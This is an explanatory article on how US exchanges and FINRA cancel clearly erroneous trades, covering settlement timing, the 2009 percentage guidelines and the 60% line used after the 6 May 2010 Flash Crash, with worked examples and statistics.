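# Clearly erroneous trade rules: cancelling automated trades after the fact, and what this means for AI incidents

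## What does it mean to cancel a trade that has already happened?

Clearly erroneous trade rules allow US stock exchanges to cancel a completed trade whose price was far out of line with the market. Cancelling a trade makes it void, so neither side owes the other money or shares. The usual terms in rulebooks are "break" and "nullify", and traders say "bust". An exchange compares the trade's price with a reference price, usually that of the last sale any market reported before the disputed trade. Its rules set how large the gap must be for the trade to be cancelled. The causes of such trades range from a mistyped order to a malfunctioning program.

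The best-known use of the power followed the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes that afternoon and soon recovered, and some securities traded as low as one cent. Twelve days later, the staffs of two federal agencies, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Its appendix on how the stock market worked at the time treats cancellation as a rare exception to the principle that parties should honour their trades.

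### The market and its rule-makers

The same US stocks trade on many venues at once. Shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) also trade on Nasdaq, on smaller exchanges, and off the exchanges. Off-exchange trades happen in dark pools, which are private trading systems that do not show their prices to the public, or inside brokerage firms that fill their customers' orders themselves. The NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1% in 2005 to 25.1% in 2009, according to CFTC and SEC staff. In September 2009, dark pools and brokers' internal trading together handled about a quarter of all volume. New venues are still joining. In July 2026, DTCC, the company that processes nearly all US stock trades after they happen, issued a notice for the launch of the Texas Stock Exchange.

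Each exchange is a self-regulatory organization. It writes and enforces rules for its member firms, and it must file proposed rule changes with the SEC, which oversees it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the equivalent body for brokers, and its rules cover trades made off the exchanges. The SEC approves the rules on cancellation, but an officer of an exchange or of FINRA decides whether a particular trade stands.

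One faulty order can therefore leave trades on several exchanges, each with its own officer to rule on them. In 2010 the exchanges usually held a conference call when that happened, though each kept the right to decide for itself. Under rules announced that January, FINRA generally cancels an off-exchange trade if an exchange has cancelled trades at about the same price and time, and lets the trade stand if any exchange has let such trades stand (FINRA, 2010). It does this to be fair between investors, who often don't know which venue filled their order.

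### Orders and market makers

An investor reaches these venues through a broker, and her control over the price depends on the type of order she gives. A market order buys or sells at the best price available. It will almost certainly go through, but nothing limits how bad the price can be. A limit order sets the worst price she will accept, but the trade may never happen. A stop-loss order takes effect only if the stock falls to a price she has chosen in advance, when it usually becomes a market order to sell. It is meant to cap her loss and does so in an ordinary market.

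Every trade needs someone on the other side. Market makers are firms that register with an exchange to provide this by continuously posting a price at which they will buy (a bid) and a price at which they will sell (an offer). In 2010, exchanges generally did not require those prices to be close to the market. They had once required quotes "reasonably related to the prevailing market", but dropped the requirement on the grounds that fast, competitive electronic trading made it unnecessary. A market maker that did not want to trade could therefore meet its obligation with a stub quote, a placeholder such as a bid of one cent that it never expected anyone to use.

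In a falling market, a stop-loss order can end up selling at a stub quote. The drop in price triggers the order, which becomes a market order and takes the best price available. If other sellers have already used up the serious bids, that price may be the stub quote. Some exchanges had a partial safeguard. BATS, then one of the larger ones, cancelled any part of a market order that would have executed more than 50 cents or 5%, whichever was greater, away from the best price quoted anywhere when the order arrived. Nasdaq had a similar limit of 25 cents or 5%.

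### From order to settlement

Suppose an investor tells her broker to sell 100 shares. The broker sends the order to an exchange, and she can withdraw it until the exchange's computer matches it with a bid. A great many orders are withdrawn before they are matched. Once hers is matched, she has a trade. Some exchanges in 2010 responded to an incoming order in less than a thousandth of a second, so she may have very little time to change her mind.

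The trade's price and size then go out on the consolidated tape, the common public record of all executions in listed stocks, on and off the exchanges. Other traders, many of them programs, react to what they see there. The CFTC and SEC staffs give the example of a stock that last traded at $20 when one firm's malfunctioning computer causes a run of trades above $50. Other firms' automated systems may follow within moments, spreading the error to markets where the first firm never traded. Cancelling the original trades later does not undo the decisions other traders made in response.

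Clearing begins at the same time. According to DTCC's *The Lifecycle of a Trade*, the exchange sends the details to the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), a DTCC subsidiary. NSCC confirms them and then steps in between the two firms, so that each deals with NSCC and neither has to worry that the other will go bankrupt before the trade settles. It also offsets each firm's purchases of a stock against its sales, so a firm that bought 5,000 shares during the day and sold 4,900 has to receive only 100.

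Settlement, the last step, is the exchange of shares for money. A second DTCC subsidiary, the Depository Trust Company, holds securities for the firms and keeps the ownership records. At settlement it moves the shares electronically from the selling firm's account to NSCC's and then to the buying firm's, while the firms' banks move the cash.

The delay between a trade and its settlement has become shorter. The law firm Goodwin (2017) reports that it was five business days until 1993 and then three. Three was still the standard in May 2010, so a trade made on Thursday 6 May was due to settle on Tuesday 11 May. The SEC (2017) cut the delay to two days from 5 September 2017. According to the SEC's *New "T+1" Settlement Cycle*, a bulletin for investors, the standard has been one business day since 28 May 2024. It remains one day in 2026. In DTCC's *Universal Trade Capture (UTC) 24x5 Trade Processing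 FAQ*, a trade made on 13 July 2026 settles on 14 July.

Trades are cancelled between the match and settlement, in practice within the first hours of that period. FINRA's officers are generally to act within 30 minutes of learning of a trade, and in extraordinary circumstances no later than the start of trading the next day. In 2010 that outer deadline fell at least two full business days before settlement. Now it falls on the morning of settlement day, and the shares are due to move by that evening. FINRA's current rule, *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, allows an officer to void several days of trading in a security if all of it rested on the same grossly mistaken information about the issue, but it explicitly excludes trades that have already reached their settlement date.

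Even inside the window, a mass cancellation makes work for the clearing house. On the evening of 6 May 2010, NSCC had to delay its end-of-day processing because the exchanges had cancelled so many trades and were late in submitting their data. Every firm still paid what it owed on time the next morning. Trade data used to reach NSCC through separate systems that ran in batches, but since February 2014 NSCC's rules have required exchanges to submit each trade in real time, as Markets Media reports. By the time anybody notices a mistake now, the clearing house already has the trade on file, and the cancellation has to follow as a second message.

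### One hundred shares at one cent

Suppose an investor owns 100 shares of a stock trading at $40 and has a stop-loss order at $38. The market drops suddenly and triggers her order. The only bid left is a market maker's stub quote, so she sells all 100 shares for one cent each. A few minutes later the stock is back at $40. She is owed $1 and must deliver shares worth $4,000.

The trade could stand, or the exchange could cancel it. An official could also adjust it, letting the sale stand but changing its price to one nearer the market, say $36. Or the investor could leave the first trade alone and make an opposite one, buying 100 shares from somebody else at $40. The table leaves out fees.

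| | Seller ends with | Market maker ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Trade stands | $1 and no shares | 100 shares, for which it paid $1 |
| Trade cancelled | 100 shares, as before | Nothing, as before |
| Price adjusted to $36 | $3,600 and no shares | 100 shares, for which it paid $3,600 |
| Trade stands, seller buys back at $40 | 100 shares, and $3,999 less cash | 100 shares, for which it paid $1 |

If the investor makes the opposite trade, she gets her shares back but permanently loses $3,999, which the market maker gains. She needs nobody's permission, only a willing seller at the current price, and she can do it at any time, even long after settlement. Cancellation takes the gain away from the market maker. If the market maker has already sold the 100 shares to someone else, it would owe that buyer shares it will no longer receive from the investor.

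Adjusting the trade, rather than cancelling it, would preserve the sale the investor wanted. FINRA's *SEC Approves Changes to Rule on Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2003) includes the text of Nasdaq's rule at the time, which let an officer change a trade's price or size to put both parties as nearly as possible where they would have been without the error. To do that, someone must decide what the price would have been. In the example, $36 is a guess, and $37.50 would be as easy to defend. To cancel the trade, an officer only has to judge that one cent was wrong. FINRA gave up the power to adjust trades in its February 2010 rules, and its officers have since been able only to declare them void. But cancelling doesn't always put the investor where she would have been without the error either. If the stock had stayed down at $30, she would have got back shares she had meant to sell at about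 $38.

### Where the power comes from

A trade that has already happened can be cancelled partly because it settles after a delay. Until settlement, the seller still has the shares and the buyer still has the money. The trade is a set of promises that the clearing system has recorded but not yet carried out. Voiding a promise is far easier than recovering property from someone who may have sold it, pledged it or gone out of business.

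An exchange can cancel a trade only if its records show exactly which trade it was and who made it. Under the 2003 Nasdaq rule, the officer could review a disputed trade only if Nasdaq could readily identify both parties through its own systems. A firm that complained was supposed to give the security, the number of shares, the price and the name of the firm on the other side. Cancellation is routine enough to be built into the data formats. FINRA's *NYSE TRF FIX Specification*, a technical manual for firms that report off-exchange trades, lists separate message types for reporting, cancelling and reversing a trade.

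Trading firms also consent to cancellations in advance. To trade on an exchange, a firm becomes a member and accepts the rulebook, and its customers trade through it. Under the 2003 rule, an officer's decision was binding on both parties unless one of them appealed, and a member that refused to carry it out was guilty of misconduct. The parties could still go to arbitration afterwards. Because members have already agreed to the rules, the exchange can settle the matter in half an hour, without a court order or new agreement from the party that stands to lose.

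The CFTC and SEC staffs justify cancellation with an idea from contract law. At some prices, they argue, it is unrealistic to suppose that the two sides had reached a "meeting of the minds". The stub quote is the clearest case. The seller wanted roughly the market price, the market maker wanted no trade at all, and neither had agreed to one cent in any ordinary sense. But the seller did choose an order with no price limit, and it executed as such orders do. A limit order would have protected her, and in its 2010 notice FINRA reminds firms that they are responsible for entering the appropriate price and type of order.

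The exchanges approach that argument mainly by looking at the price, rather than at what anyone intended. They treat a price far enough from the market as the sign of a mistake. The rules are far from a pure theory of consent. If a thief breaks into a brokerage account and trades with it, the owner has not agreed to the trades, yet FINRA treats them as fraud, outside its power to cancel.

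## How did exchanges decide that a trade was clearly erroneous before the Flash Crash?

Until October 2009, each exchange had its own rule for cancelling trades. According to an announcement by the SEC (2009), some cancelled a trade only if its price was more than a fixed distance from the market, while others left the decision largely to an official's judgment. The time allowed for a review also varied. Ten exchanges then adopted a common test based on percentages, which had been in force for seven months when the Flash Crash happened.

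### NASD Rule 11890

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which later became FINRA, owned Nasdaq in the 1990s. Until 1990 it had no power to cancel a trade, even one with an obvious mistake. One of the complaints that led to a change concerned a trade on SelectNet, an electronic trading system, at a price ten points (ten dollars a share) away from the best quotes, according to the SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval to Amendment Nos. 2, 3, and 4* (1998). The member that complained argued that the price had to be an error, but the firm on the other side refused to cancel, and NASD could not force it to. In April 1990 the SEC approved the provision that became NASD Rule 11890, which let NASD settle such disputes quickly, much as an exchange floor official would.

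The rule covered any trade with an obvious error in one of its terms, such as the price, the number of shares or the security. It set no percentage threshold for price errors. At first, an official had to find both that the trade was clearly erroneous and that it harmed the market or investors. A firm could complain at any time on the day of the trade while Nasdaq was open.

In 1998 the SEC approved changes that made the process much faster. Firms now had to complain within 30 minutes of most trades, and the time to appeal fell from four trading hours to 30 minutes. Officers gained the power to adjust trades. They could also act without a complaint when one of Nasdaq's own systems malfunctioned, because the parties to a bad trade sometimes didn't know about the error. A firm could no longer withdraw a complaint unless the other side agreed, presumably to stop firms from complaining, waiting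 to see whether the trade turned profitable, and dropping the matter if it did.

Twelve Nasdaq officers, including its president, could rule on whether a trade was clearly erroneous. They generally decided within an hour of receiving the last submission. Under the 2003 version of the rule, which FINRA still publishes, the president or a designated executive vice president could also void a trade in "extraordinary market conditions" without finding any error in it, if that officer judged this necessary for a fair and orderly market.

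In May 2008 the SEC agreed that Nasdaq should limit its rule to obvious errors, because ruling on trades made from hacked accounts would have required officers to do a more difficult analysis of the facts. FINRA cited that decision in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2009) to support excluding such trades from its own rule.

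### Why the differences mattered in 2008

NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange in the same group as the NYSE, also relied on judgment. Under its rule, an officer decided whether a trade was clearly erroneous "with a view toward maintaining a fair and orderly market". In practice, officers followed informal guidelines on the exchange's website, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2009). The NYSE itself had only an interim rule for cancelling or adjusting trades, which it had extended until 4 October 2009, according to the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2009).

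Suppose a malfunctioning program sells the same stock at $37 on two exchanges while the market is at $40. One exchange cancels only trades at least 10% away from the market price, so the trade there stands. At the other, an officer thinks $37 is absurd and cancels the trade. The firm is left with one of its two bad trades, and one buyer keeps the stock while the other loses it. Different deadlines could produce the same result. NYSE Arca gave firms 15 minutes to complain, while Nasdaq's 2003 rule gave them 30, so a complaint sent to both after 20 minutes would have been too late only at NYSE Arca.

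These differences mattered less when bad trades were rare. In autumn 2008, extreme volatility during the financial crisis caused substantially more erroneous trades, and the SEC says the inconsistency then became particularly evident. Large genuine price moves must also have made it harder for an officer to recognise a bad price by eye.

### The common standard of October 2009

NYSE Arca led the exchanges in drafting a model rule with SEC staff. The SEC received no comment letters on NYSE Arca's own version and approved it on 22 September 2009 in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1* (2009). The new rules took effect on all ten exchanges on 5 October.

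A review usually began with a complaint from a firm, which had to reach the exchange electronically within 30 minutes of the trade. The firm had to identify the trade and explain why it thought the trade was a mistake. If the order had come through another exchange, that exchange could have up to 30 minutes more. An officer could also accept a complaint up to an hour after the trade if the price was extreme, meaning that it differed from the market price by more than three times the normal threshold or was outside the stock's range over the previous 52 weeks.

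The officer compared the price with the last sale on the consolidated tape before the disputed trade. If the gap was below the threshold, the complaint went no further, and the exchange did not have to notify the other party. Otherwise, the exchange notified the other party and could ask both firms for more information, which they had 30 minutes to supply. The officer generally had to rule within 30 minutes of receiving the complaint, and at the latest before regular trading began the next day. A ruling made after 30 minutes was still valid.

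Officers could also start a review themselves. NYSE Arca had previously allowed this only when a system malfunctioned. The exchange wanted the wider power because one error often produces many trades among many firms, some of which may not complain.

The exchanges also gave up the power to adjust trades, as FINRA did a few months later, so an officer could only cancel a trade or let it stand.

### The percentage test

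For a sale at too low a price, the distance from the market is:

distance = (reference price − trade price) ÷ reference price × 100%

For a purchase at too high a price, the subtraction was reversed. A trade was eligible for cancellation if the distance was at least the numerical guideline for that stock.

| Reference price or type of case | Regular hours (9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m.) | Outside regular hours |
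|---|---|---|
| Up to and including $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Above $25, up to and including $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| One firm's complaint about five or more securities | 10% | 10% |

For leveraged funds, which aim to move by a multiple of their index's movement, the exchange multiplied the regular-hours guideline by that multiple, doubling it for a fund designed to move twice as far as its index.

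For a stock with a reference price of $40, the guideline is 5% during regular hours, so the exchange can cancel a sale at $38.00 or less. A sale at $37.90 is 5.25% below the reference price, so the exchange can cancel it, while a sale at $38.10 is only 4.75% below and stands. Outside regular hours, the threshold falls to $36.00.

The steps in the table made the threshold jump at certain prices. With a reference price of $25.00, a sale qualified for review at $22.50 or less. With a reference price of $25.01, it qualified at $23.75 or less. A one-cent difference in the reference price roughly halved the loss a seller had to suffer before she could request a review. NYSE Arca described the percentages as a general consensus, based on the experience of a market-wide group. Any set of fixed steps would probably produce similar jumps.

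The threshold for five or more securities could also hurt a firm that had made errors in more stocks. The sale at $37.90 qualified on its own, but if the same firm complained about four other stocks at the same time, the guideline rose to 10% and the sale stood. Sending separate emails did not help, because the exchange combined the firm's complaints into a single filing. The deleted wording in NYSE Arca's *Text of the Proposed Rule Change* shows that this version of the rule treated a multi-stock event as one firm's complaint about several securities. The September 2010 amendments added the test of trades within five minutes of each other.

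### A mistaken order for 10,000 shares

The last sale is a poor reference price when one large order causes a series of trades, because each trade becomes the last sale for the next. In an example from NYSE Arca's filing with the SEC, a stock last sold at $10.00. A customer means to buy 1,000 shares but enters a market order for 10,000. The exchange has 1,000 shares on offer at $10.00, another 1,000 at $10.20, and so on in steps of 20 cents up to $11.80. The order buys them all.

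Each trade in this series is at most 2% above the one before it, so none would come near the 10% guideline if the officer compared it with the previous sale. The rule therefore allowed the officer to use the last sale before the whole series, which was $10.00. Trades at $11.00 and above were then at least 10% away, so the customer could ask for a ruling on the last five trades but not the first five.

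Even if the officer cancels all five eligible trades, the customer has bought 5,000 shares for $52,000, when it wanted 1,000 for about $10,000. The definition of a clearly erroneous trade still included an obvious error in the number of shares, but the new test measured only price, so a mistake about quantity counted only to the extent that it moved the price. Under the 2003 Nasdaq rule, an officer could have reduced the size of the trade. The new rule removed that chance of a fuller remedy, but the customer could predict its results.

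### What officers could still take into account

Even when a trade met the percentage test, the officer could weigh "additional factors" before deciding whether it was clearly erroneous. These included system malfunctions, the stock's usual volume and volatility, recent news, a trading halt that had just ended, a stock split, overall market conditions, and whether the reports on the consolidated tape were valid.

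Some of these factors help separate a mistake from a real change in value. If a company with a $40 stock announces terrible results and the shares sell at $36 a second later, the sale is 10% below the last price but may be reasonable. A stock split can also make a correct price look wrong. In a two-for-one split, each share becomes two, so a $40 stock should then trade at about $20. An officer who used the old price would mistakenly find a 50% error.

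During extreme volatility, widespread system problems or other unusual circumstances, the officer could also choose a different reference price, such as the day's opening price, the previous day's close or the current best quotes. A separate provision used S&P 500 futures, contracts that trade before the stock exchanges open and whose prices reflect expectations for the broad market. If the futures were up or down by at least 3% at 9:15 a.m., the exchange could double the guidelines for the first half hour of trading. At 5%, it could triple them. With the guidelines tripled, a sale of a stock with a $40 reference price might have to be at $34 or less to qualify.

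A firm that disagreed with a ruling had 30 minutes to appeal. Under NYSE Arca's *Rule 7.10*, appeals went to a panel made up of the exchange's chief regulatory officer, or someone that officer chose, and representatives of two member firms. Nobody connected with either party could sit on it. The panel generally decided the same day. A firm that lost its appeal paid $500 but could still take the dispute to arbitration. When several exchanges ruled together, however, they could declare their decision final, with no appeal, on the grounds that the market needed immediate certainty.

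### A minimum threshold without a maximum

The common standard gave traders fairly good protection against an unexpected cancellation after a small price move. Exchanges generally could not cancel trades below the numerical guidelines, but the 2009 text allowed an officer to use a lower guideline during a system malfunction, or in extraordinary circumstances when acting without a complaint. Outside those cases, a trader who sold a $40 stock at $38.10 could be confident that the sale would stand. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010) slightly overstates the rule when it says that exchanges had no discretion to cancel trades below the guidelines.

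A trader who sold much further from the market price could not be sure whether the trade would stand, because exchanges could choose a higher threshold. Under the rule, a trade "may be found" clearly erroneous "only if" it met the guideline, so an exchange could let a trade stand even if it did. Two provisions expressly allowed a higher threshold. An exchange could raise the threshold after it had warned the market of an error, if the price was returning to normal but was still beyond the usual limit. When an error affected several exchanges, they could also agree on a higher threshold so that they all applied the same one.

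The SEC supported joint rulings because they made consistent treatment more likely, and the experience of 2008 was a good reason to want that. But the rule set no upper limit on the threshold for cancelling trades and no method for choosing it. Suppose a fund sells a $40 stock at $30 during a sudden fall, which is 25% below the reference price and five times the guideline. The exchanges might cancel the sale, or they might set the threshold at 30% and let it stand. Until they announce a decision, the fund doesn't know whether it still owns the shares. If it buys replacements and the exchanges then cancel the sale, it has twice as many shares as it wanted.

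On 6 May 2010, the exchanges chose a threshold of 60% away from the reference price. If a stock's reference price was $40, they would cancel a sale only at $16 or less.

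## Which Flash Crash trades were cancelled, and why was the line drawn at 60%?

Exchanges cancelled an average of about 118 trades a day between 1 April and 5 May 2010, according to the preliminary findings of the CFTC and SEC staffs. For 6 May, the day of the Flash Crash, they cancelled 18,945, about 160 times as many, and FINRA cancelled another 1,816 made off the exchanges. Well over 90% of these 20,761 trades were at least 60% away from the security's price at 2:40 p.m. Officials had settled on this 60% threshold as the market closed. Thousands of other trades stood, even though their prices were 30%, 40% or 50% too low.

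### How shares came to trade at one cent

Share prices were already falling that day, partly because investors feared Greece would default on its debt. By 2 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down about 1.5%. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chair, told a House subcommittee that the index lost 573 points in the five minutes after 2:42 and then regained 543 in about a minute and a half (*Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, 2010). Its low, at 2:47, was 9.16% below the previous day's close. It ended the day down 3.2%.

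FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a news report on the final findings that the two agencies' staffs published that September, describes two shortages of buyers. The first was in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index. A fund manager's program was selling a large quantity of these contracts, and the price fell until the futures exchange's system paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. The price then rebounded. The second shortage, in individual shares, began at about 2:45 and was mostly over by 3 p.m. More than three quarters of the trades later cancelled took place between 2:45 and 2:55, so many happened while the market as a whole was already recovering.

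Automated trading firms supplied much of the buying interest in 2010, and most had no duty to keep supplying it. Schapiro said some of them withdrew after prices fell quickly, and acknowledged that their risk models might have given them good reason to. In the exchanges' own data, the ten largest suppliers of bids and offers on each exchange together seem to have supplied more shares than they took throughout the hour from 2 p.m. to 3 p.m. But that total covers thousands of securities and doesn't account for price. A firm could have kept buying Intel, which fell only about 4%, and stopped trading a small fund completely, with little effect on the total.

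Differences between the exchanges may have made the shortage worse. When a stock's price moved too far, the NYSE switched it from automatic trading to a slower manual auction, as happened with roughly 1,000 securities between 2:30 and 3 p.m. Some people argued that this drove impatient sellers to other exchanges, where there were fewer bids, while others thought the slowdown gave buyers time to arrive. At 2:37 Nasdaq also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, as an exchange may do when another repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. NYSE Arca denied having any problem that justified this. In May the staffs had not yet reached a view on either question.

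Falling prices also triggered stop-loss orders, which could end up selling at stub quotes.

Shares of Accenture, a large consulting company, traded at $41.78 at 2 p.m. At 2:47:47 the best bid was about $30. Seven seconds later it was one cent, and shares kept trading at that price until 2:48:01. Some of these trades took place within the same second as trades above $30, so an investor selling with a market order could receive a penny a share while others received more than $30. By 2:48:17 the price had recovered.

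Stub quotes to sell could do the same to a buyer. Shares of Sotheby's, the auction house, traded at about $32 at 2 p.m. and at $99,999.9999 at 2:57:08. At that price, 100 shares would have cost about $10 million.

The staffs found that 74% of the cancelled trades below five cents were short sales, so the sellers were not all small investors with stop-loss orders. A short seller borrows shares and sells them in the hope of buying them back for less. One who sells at one cent can make at most one cent a share, and would lose about $40 a share if the price went back to $40. Nobody would choose that trade, which is good evidence that these orders reached stub quotes by accident, whoever had placed them.

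### The decision as the market closed

Officials from the stock exchanges agreed on a common standard as trading ended, Schapiro said. They would cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price 60% or more above or below that security's last trade at or before 2:40. For a stock last traded at $40, they would cancel trades at $16 or less and at $64 or more. FINRA applied the same standard to off-exchange trades. Several options exchanges cancelled some of that afternoon's options trades the next day.

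The officials compared every trade with the security's price at 2:40, before the worst of the fall, which was a reasonable measure of what the security had been worth. Comparing each trade with the sale just before it could have meant using a price that was itself part of the collapse.

BATS later told the SEC (2010) that the exchanges were slow to announce which trades they would cancel because they needed time to decide on the percentage, and that the choice of reference price had "nothing to do" with the delay. The rules gave no method for choosing a figure above the 10% guideline for events in five or more securities. The CFTC and SEC staffs understood that exchanges typically used 10% to 20% for an ordinary mistake in one or a few securities. The officials were now dealing with hundreds of securities at once, and they had no precedent on that scale under the common rules.

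In its order, the SEC found that the process had not been clear enough to market participants and cited reports that this had added to the day's confusion.

### What the exchanges cancelled

The cancelled trades covered 5.6 million shares, which would have been worth $212.4 million at their 2:40 prices. The average cancelled trade was for about 270 shares, worth roughly $10,000. The exchanges and FINRA cancelled about one in 400 of the more than seven million trades made between 2:40 and 3:00.

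Of the 7,878 securities that traded in those 20 minutes, 326 had cancelled trades. None was in the Dow, and only 12 were in the S&P 500, but some were very well known, including Apple, Amazon and Costco. The staffs counted 7,416 cancelled trades below five cents, where the buyer was almost certainly a market maker with a stub quote. Prices that were far too high were less common, with 2,403 cancelled trades more than 60% above the security's 2:40 price.

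The distribution among the trading venues was very uneven.

| Venue | Cancelled trades | Share of cancelled trades | Share of all trades, 2:40 to 3:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | 12,306 | 59.3% | 28.8% |
| NYSE Arca | 4,903 | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Off the exchanges | 1,816 | 8.7% | 15.4% |
| BATS | 1,094 | 5.3% | 16.5% |
| Six smaller exchanges | 642 | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| NYSE | 0 | 0% | 14.6% |

The NYSE had no trades to cancel, probably because a stock in one of its slower, manual auctions could not fall to a stub quote within seconds. It was also less exposed, because it traded only its own listed stocks and about 83% of the affected securities were listed elsewhere. Accenture was listed on the NYSE, but its one-cent trades must have happened on other venues. The staffs tentatively suggested that the figure at BATS was low because the exchange did not refresh stub quotes.

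Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) made up about 11% of the securities traded but about 70% of those with cancelled trades (227 of 326). An ETF holds a collection of securities, often all the shares in an index, and its own shares trade throughout the day like a company's. The ETFs' managers told the SEC that they had no significant problems that day, and they calculated the value of the funds' holdings after the close as usual.

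The price of the fund's shares stopped tracking the value of those holdings. Market makers normally keep the two close together. If a fund's shares become cheaper than the stocks it holds, a market maker can buy the fund, sell the stocks and keep the difference. That is too risky when stock prices are changing sharply and the market maker can't be sure of selling the stocks. The staffs thought this might be one reason bids for ETFs disappeared. They were also looking at stop-loss orders from small investors and the loss of access to NYSE Arca, where almost all ETFs were listed.

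Some of the resulting prices were absurd. The Vanguard Total Stock Market fund, which tracks the whole US market, traded at $56.88 at 2 p.m. It followed the market down and part of the way back up. Then, just before 2:55, its bids collapsed, and at 2:55:32 its shares sold for 15 cents, although the market had been rising for several minutes.

Schapiro told Congress on 11 May that the exchanges had cancelled trades in 286 securities, but the staffs' report a week later counted 326. The staffs included every trade that the exchanges and FINRA had cancelled for 6 May, even the 209 from before 2:40 and the 2,301 from after 3:00, which fall outside the stated window. Without those, the total is 18,251 trades. Of all the cancelled trades, 1,163 were less than 60% away from the 2:40 price, nearly all of them after 3:00 and at prices that were too high. Exchanges were presumably still ruling on ordinary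 mistakes that day under their usual guidelines, which may explain part of the gap between 286 and 326, although the staffs do not say so.

### The trades that stood

Suppose two investors each owned 100 shares of a stock that was at $40 at 2:40 p.m. and returned to $40 by the close. During the panic, one sold at $16 and the other at $17. The exchanges cancelled the first sale, which was 60% below the 2:40 price, so that investor got back shares worth $4,000. The second sale was 57.5% below, so it stood, and that investor kept $1,700, ending the day $2,300 worse off than the first despite selling at a slightly better price.

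Shares in Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, fell from more than $60 to $39.37 in about three and a half minutes, then returned to above $60 in about one minute. The low was 36% below the 2:40 price, short of the 60% line. The exchanges would have cancelled only trades at about $25 or less, so everybody who sold near $39 had to accept the loss, which was more than $2,000 on 100 shares.

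The staffs' figures for ETFs show how many trades at a loss fell on each side of the 60% line. They cover all ETF trades between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. except those reported out of sequence.

| Price below the 2:40 level by | ETF trades | Shares | Result under the 60% line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 13,607 | 3,988,959 | Stood |
| 20% to 30% | 3,714 | 1,144,431 | Stood |
| 30% to 40% | 2,041 | 753,856 | Stood |
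| 40% to 50% | 1,151 | 320,661 | Stood |
| 50% to 60% | 1,148 | 344,774 | Stood |
| 60% to 70% | 758 | 314,030 | Cancelled |
| 70% to 80% | 505 | 233,617 | Cancelled |
| 80% to 90% | 775 | 176,632 | Cancelled |
| 90% to 100% | 9,042 | 3,251,597 | Cancelled |

In total, 21,661 ETF trades at losses of 10% to 60% stood, about twice as many as the 11,080 at larger losses. Those 21,661 trades involved about 6.6 million shares, more than in all the trades that the exchanges and FINRA cancelled that day across all securities.

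The staffs also give the dollar value of the trades in each band, which allows a rough estimate of what these sellers lost. The shares sold at 10% to 20% below their 2:40 prices brought in $145.2 million. They would have been worth between $161.4 million and $181.6 million at the 2:40 prices, so their sellers lost between $16 million and $36 million. Including the other four bands, calculated the same way, brings the total loss to between $46 million and $84 million.

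This loss is measured against the 2:40 price, which seems a fair comparison. The Dow closed slightly above its 2:42 level, so a typical seller who had waited until 4 p.m. would have received about as much as at 2:40. Some of the loss reflects a real but brief fall in the market, and funds designed to magnify market moves would have fallen further than others even in orderly trading.

The May findings give no equivalent figures for company shares, but an upper limit can be calculated for all securities together. FOW reports that about two billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 prices. Fewer than 40 million shares therefore traded more than 10% away from their 2:40 prices. The exchanges and FINRA cancelled trades covering about five million of those shares, leaving at most 35 million in trades that stood. FOW adds that investors who sold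 at these prices could still have suffered substantial losses.

Small investors with stop-loss orders were probably among those who lost money on trades that were not cancelled. Such an order could sell a stock at the bottom of the crash even if its owner would have been happy to keep it. The people on the other side of those trades made the matching gains, and some of them had been willing to buy when most firms had withdrawn.

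### Why 60%?

Schapiro's testimony and the SEC's order both report the choice of 60% without saying why it was chosen over 50% or 70%. The CFTC and SEC staffs call it relatively high and link it only to the scale of the disruption. Any fuller explanation is partly guesswork, but the figures rule out some of the alternatives.

The 10% guideline would have been a poor choice. About one security in seven dropped more than 10% below its 2:40 price, and many sales at 12% or 15% below that price must have been deliberate decisions by people who could see what was happening and wanted to get out. At 10%, the exchanges would have had to cancel about 32,700 losing ETF trades instead of 11,080. Most of the additional cancellations would have been among the trades with the smallest price drops, where it is hardest to tell a mistaken sale from a deliberate one. They would also have taken shares away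 from many buyers who had done nothing wrong.

A line at 60% isolated the trades at stub quotes well. The number of ETF trades falls steadily as the losses get larger, down to 505 in the band from 70% to 80%, and then jumps to 9,042 in the last band. Sellers with smaller losses seem to have found real buyers at bad prices, while those in the last band seem to have had no real buyers left. The idea that a trade needs a "meeting of the minds" applies much more clearly to the trades without real buyers, and an official who wanted to cancel only trades that nobody could defend would put the line somewhere in the sparse region between the two groups.

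But that argument does not explain why the line was 60% rather than, say, 50% or 80%. At 50%, the exchanges would have cancelled 1,148 more ETF trades, and at 80% they would have cancelled 1,263 fewer. Either line would still have cancelled the trades at one cent. The officials had to decide within hours of the crash, whereas the staffs needed several days to collect and check the data. The officials may have had a rough idea of the pattern, or they may have wanted a number so high that few people would dispute the cancellations.

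The case for a lower line is strongest for ETFs, because an official could have found the error by comparing a fund's price with the prices of the stocks it held, without judging what anyone had intended. A sale of Procter & Gamble at 36% below its earlier price might conceivably have been a response to terrible news about the company, but a fund that tracks the whole US market can't lose 40% of its value while the S&P 500, at its lowest point of the day, is about 8.5% below its previous close. Under the 60% line, a sale of such a fund at 40% below its 2:40 price was not cancelled.

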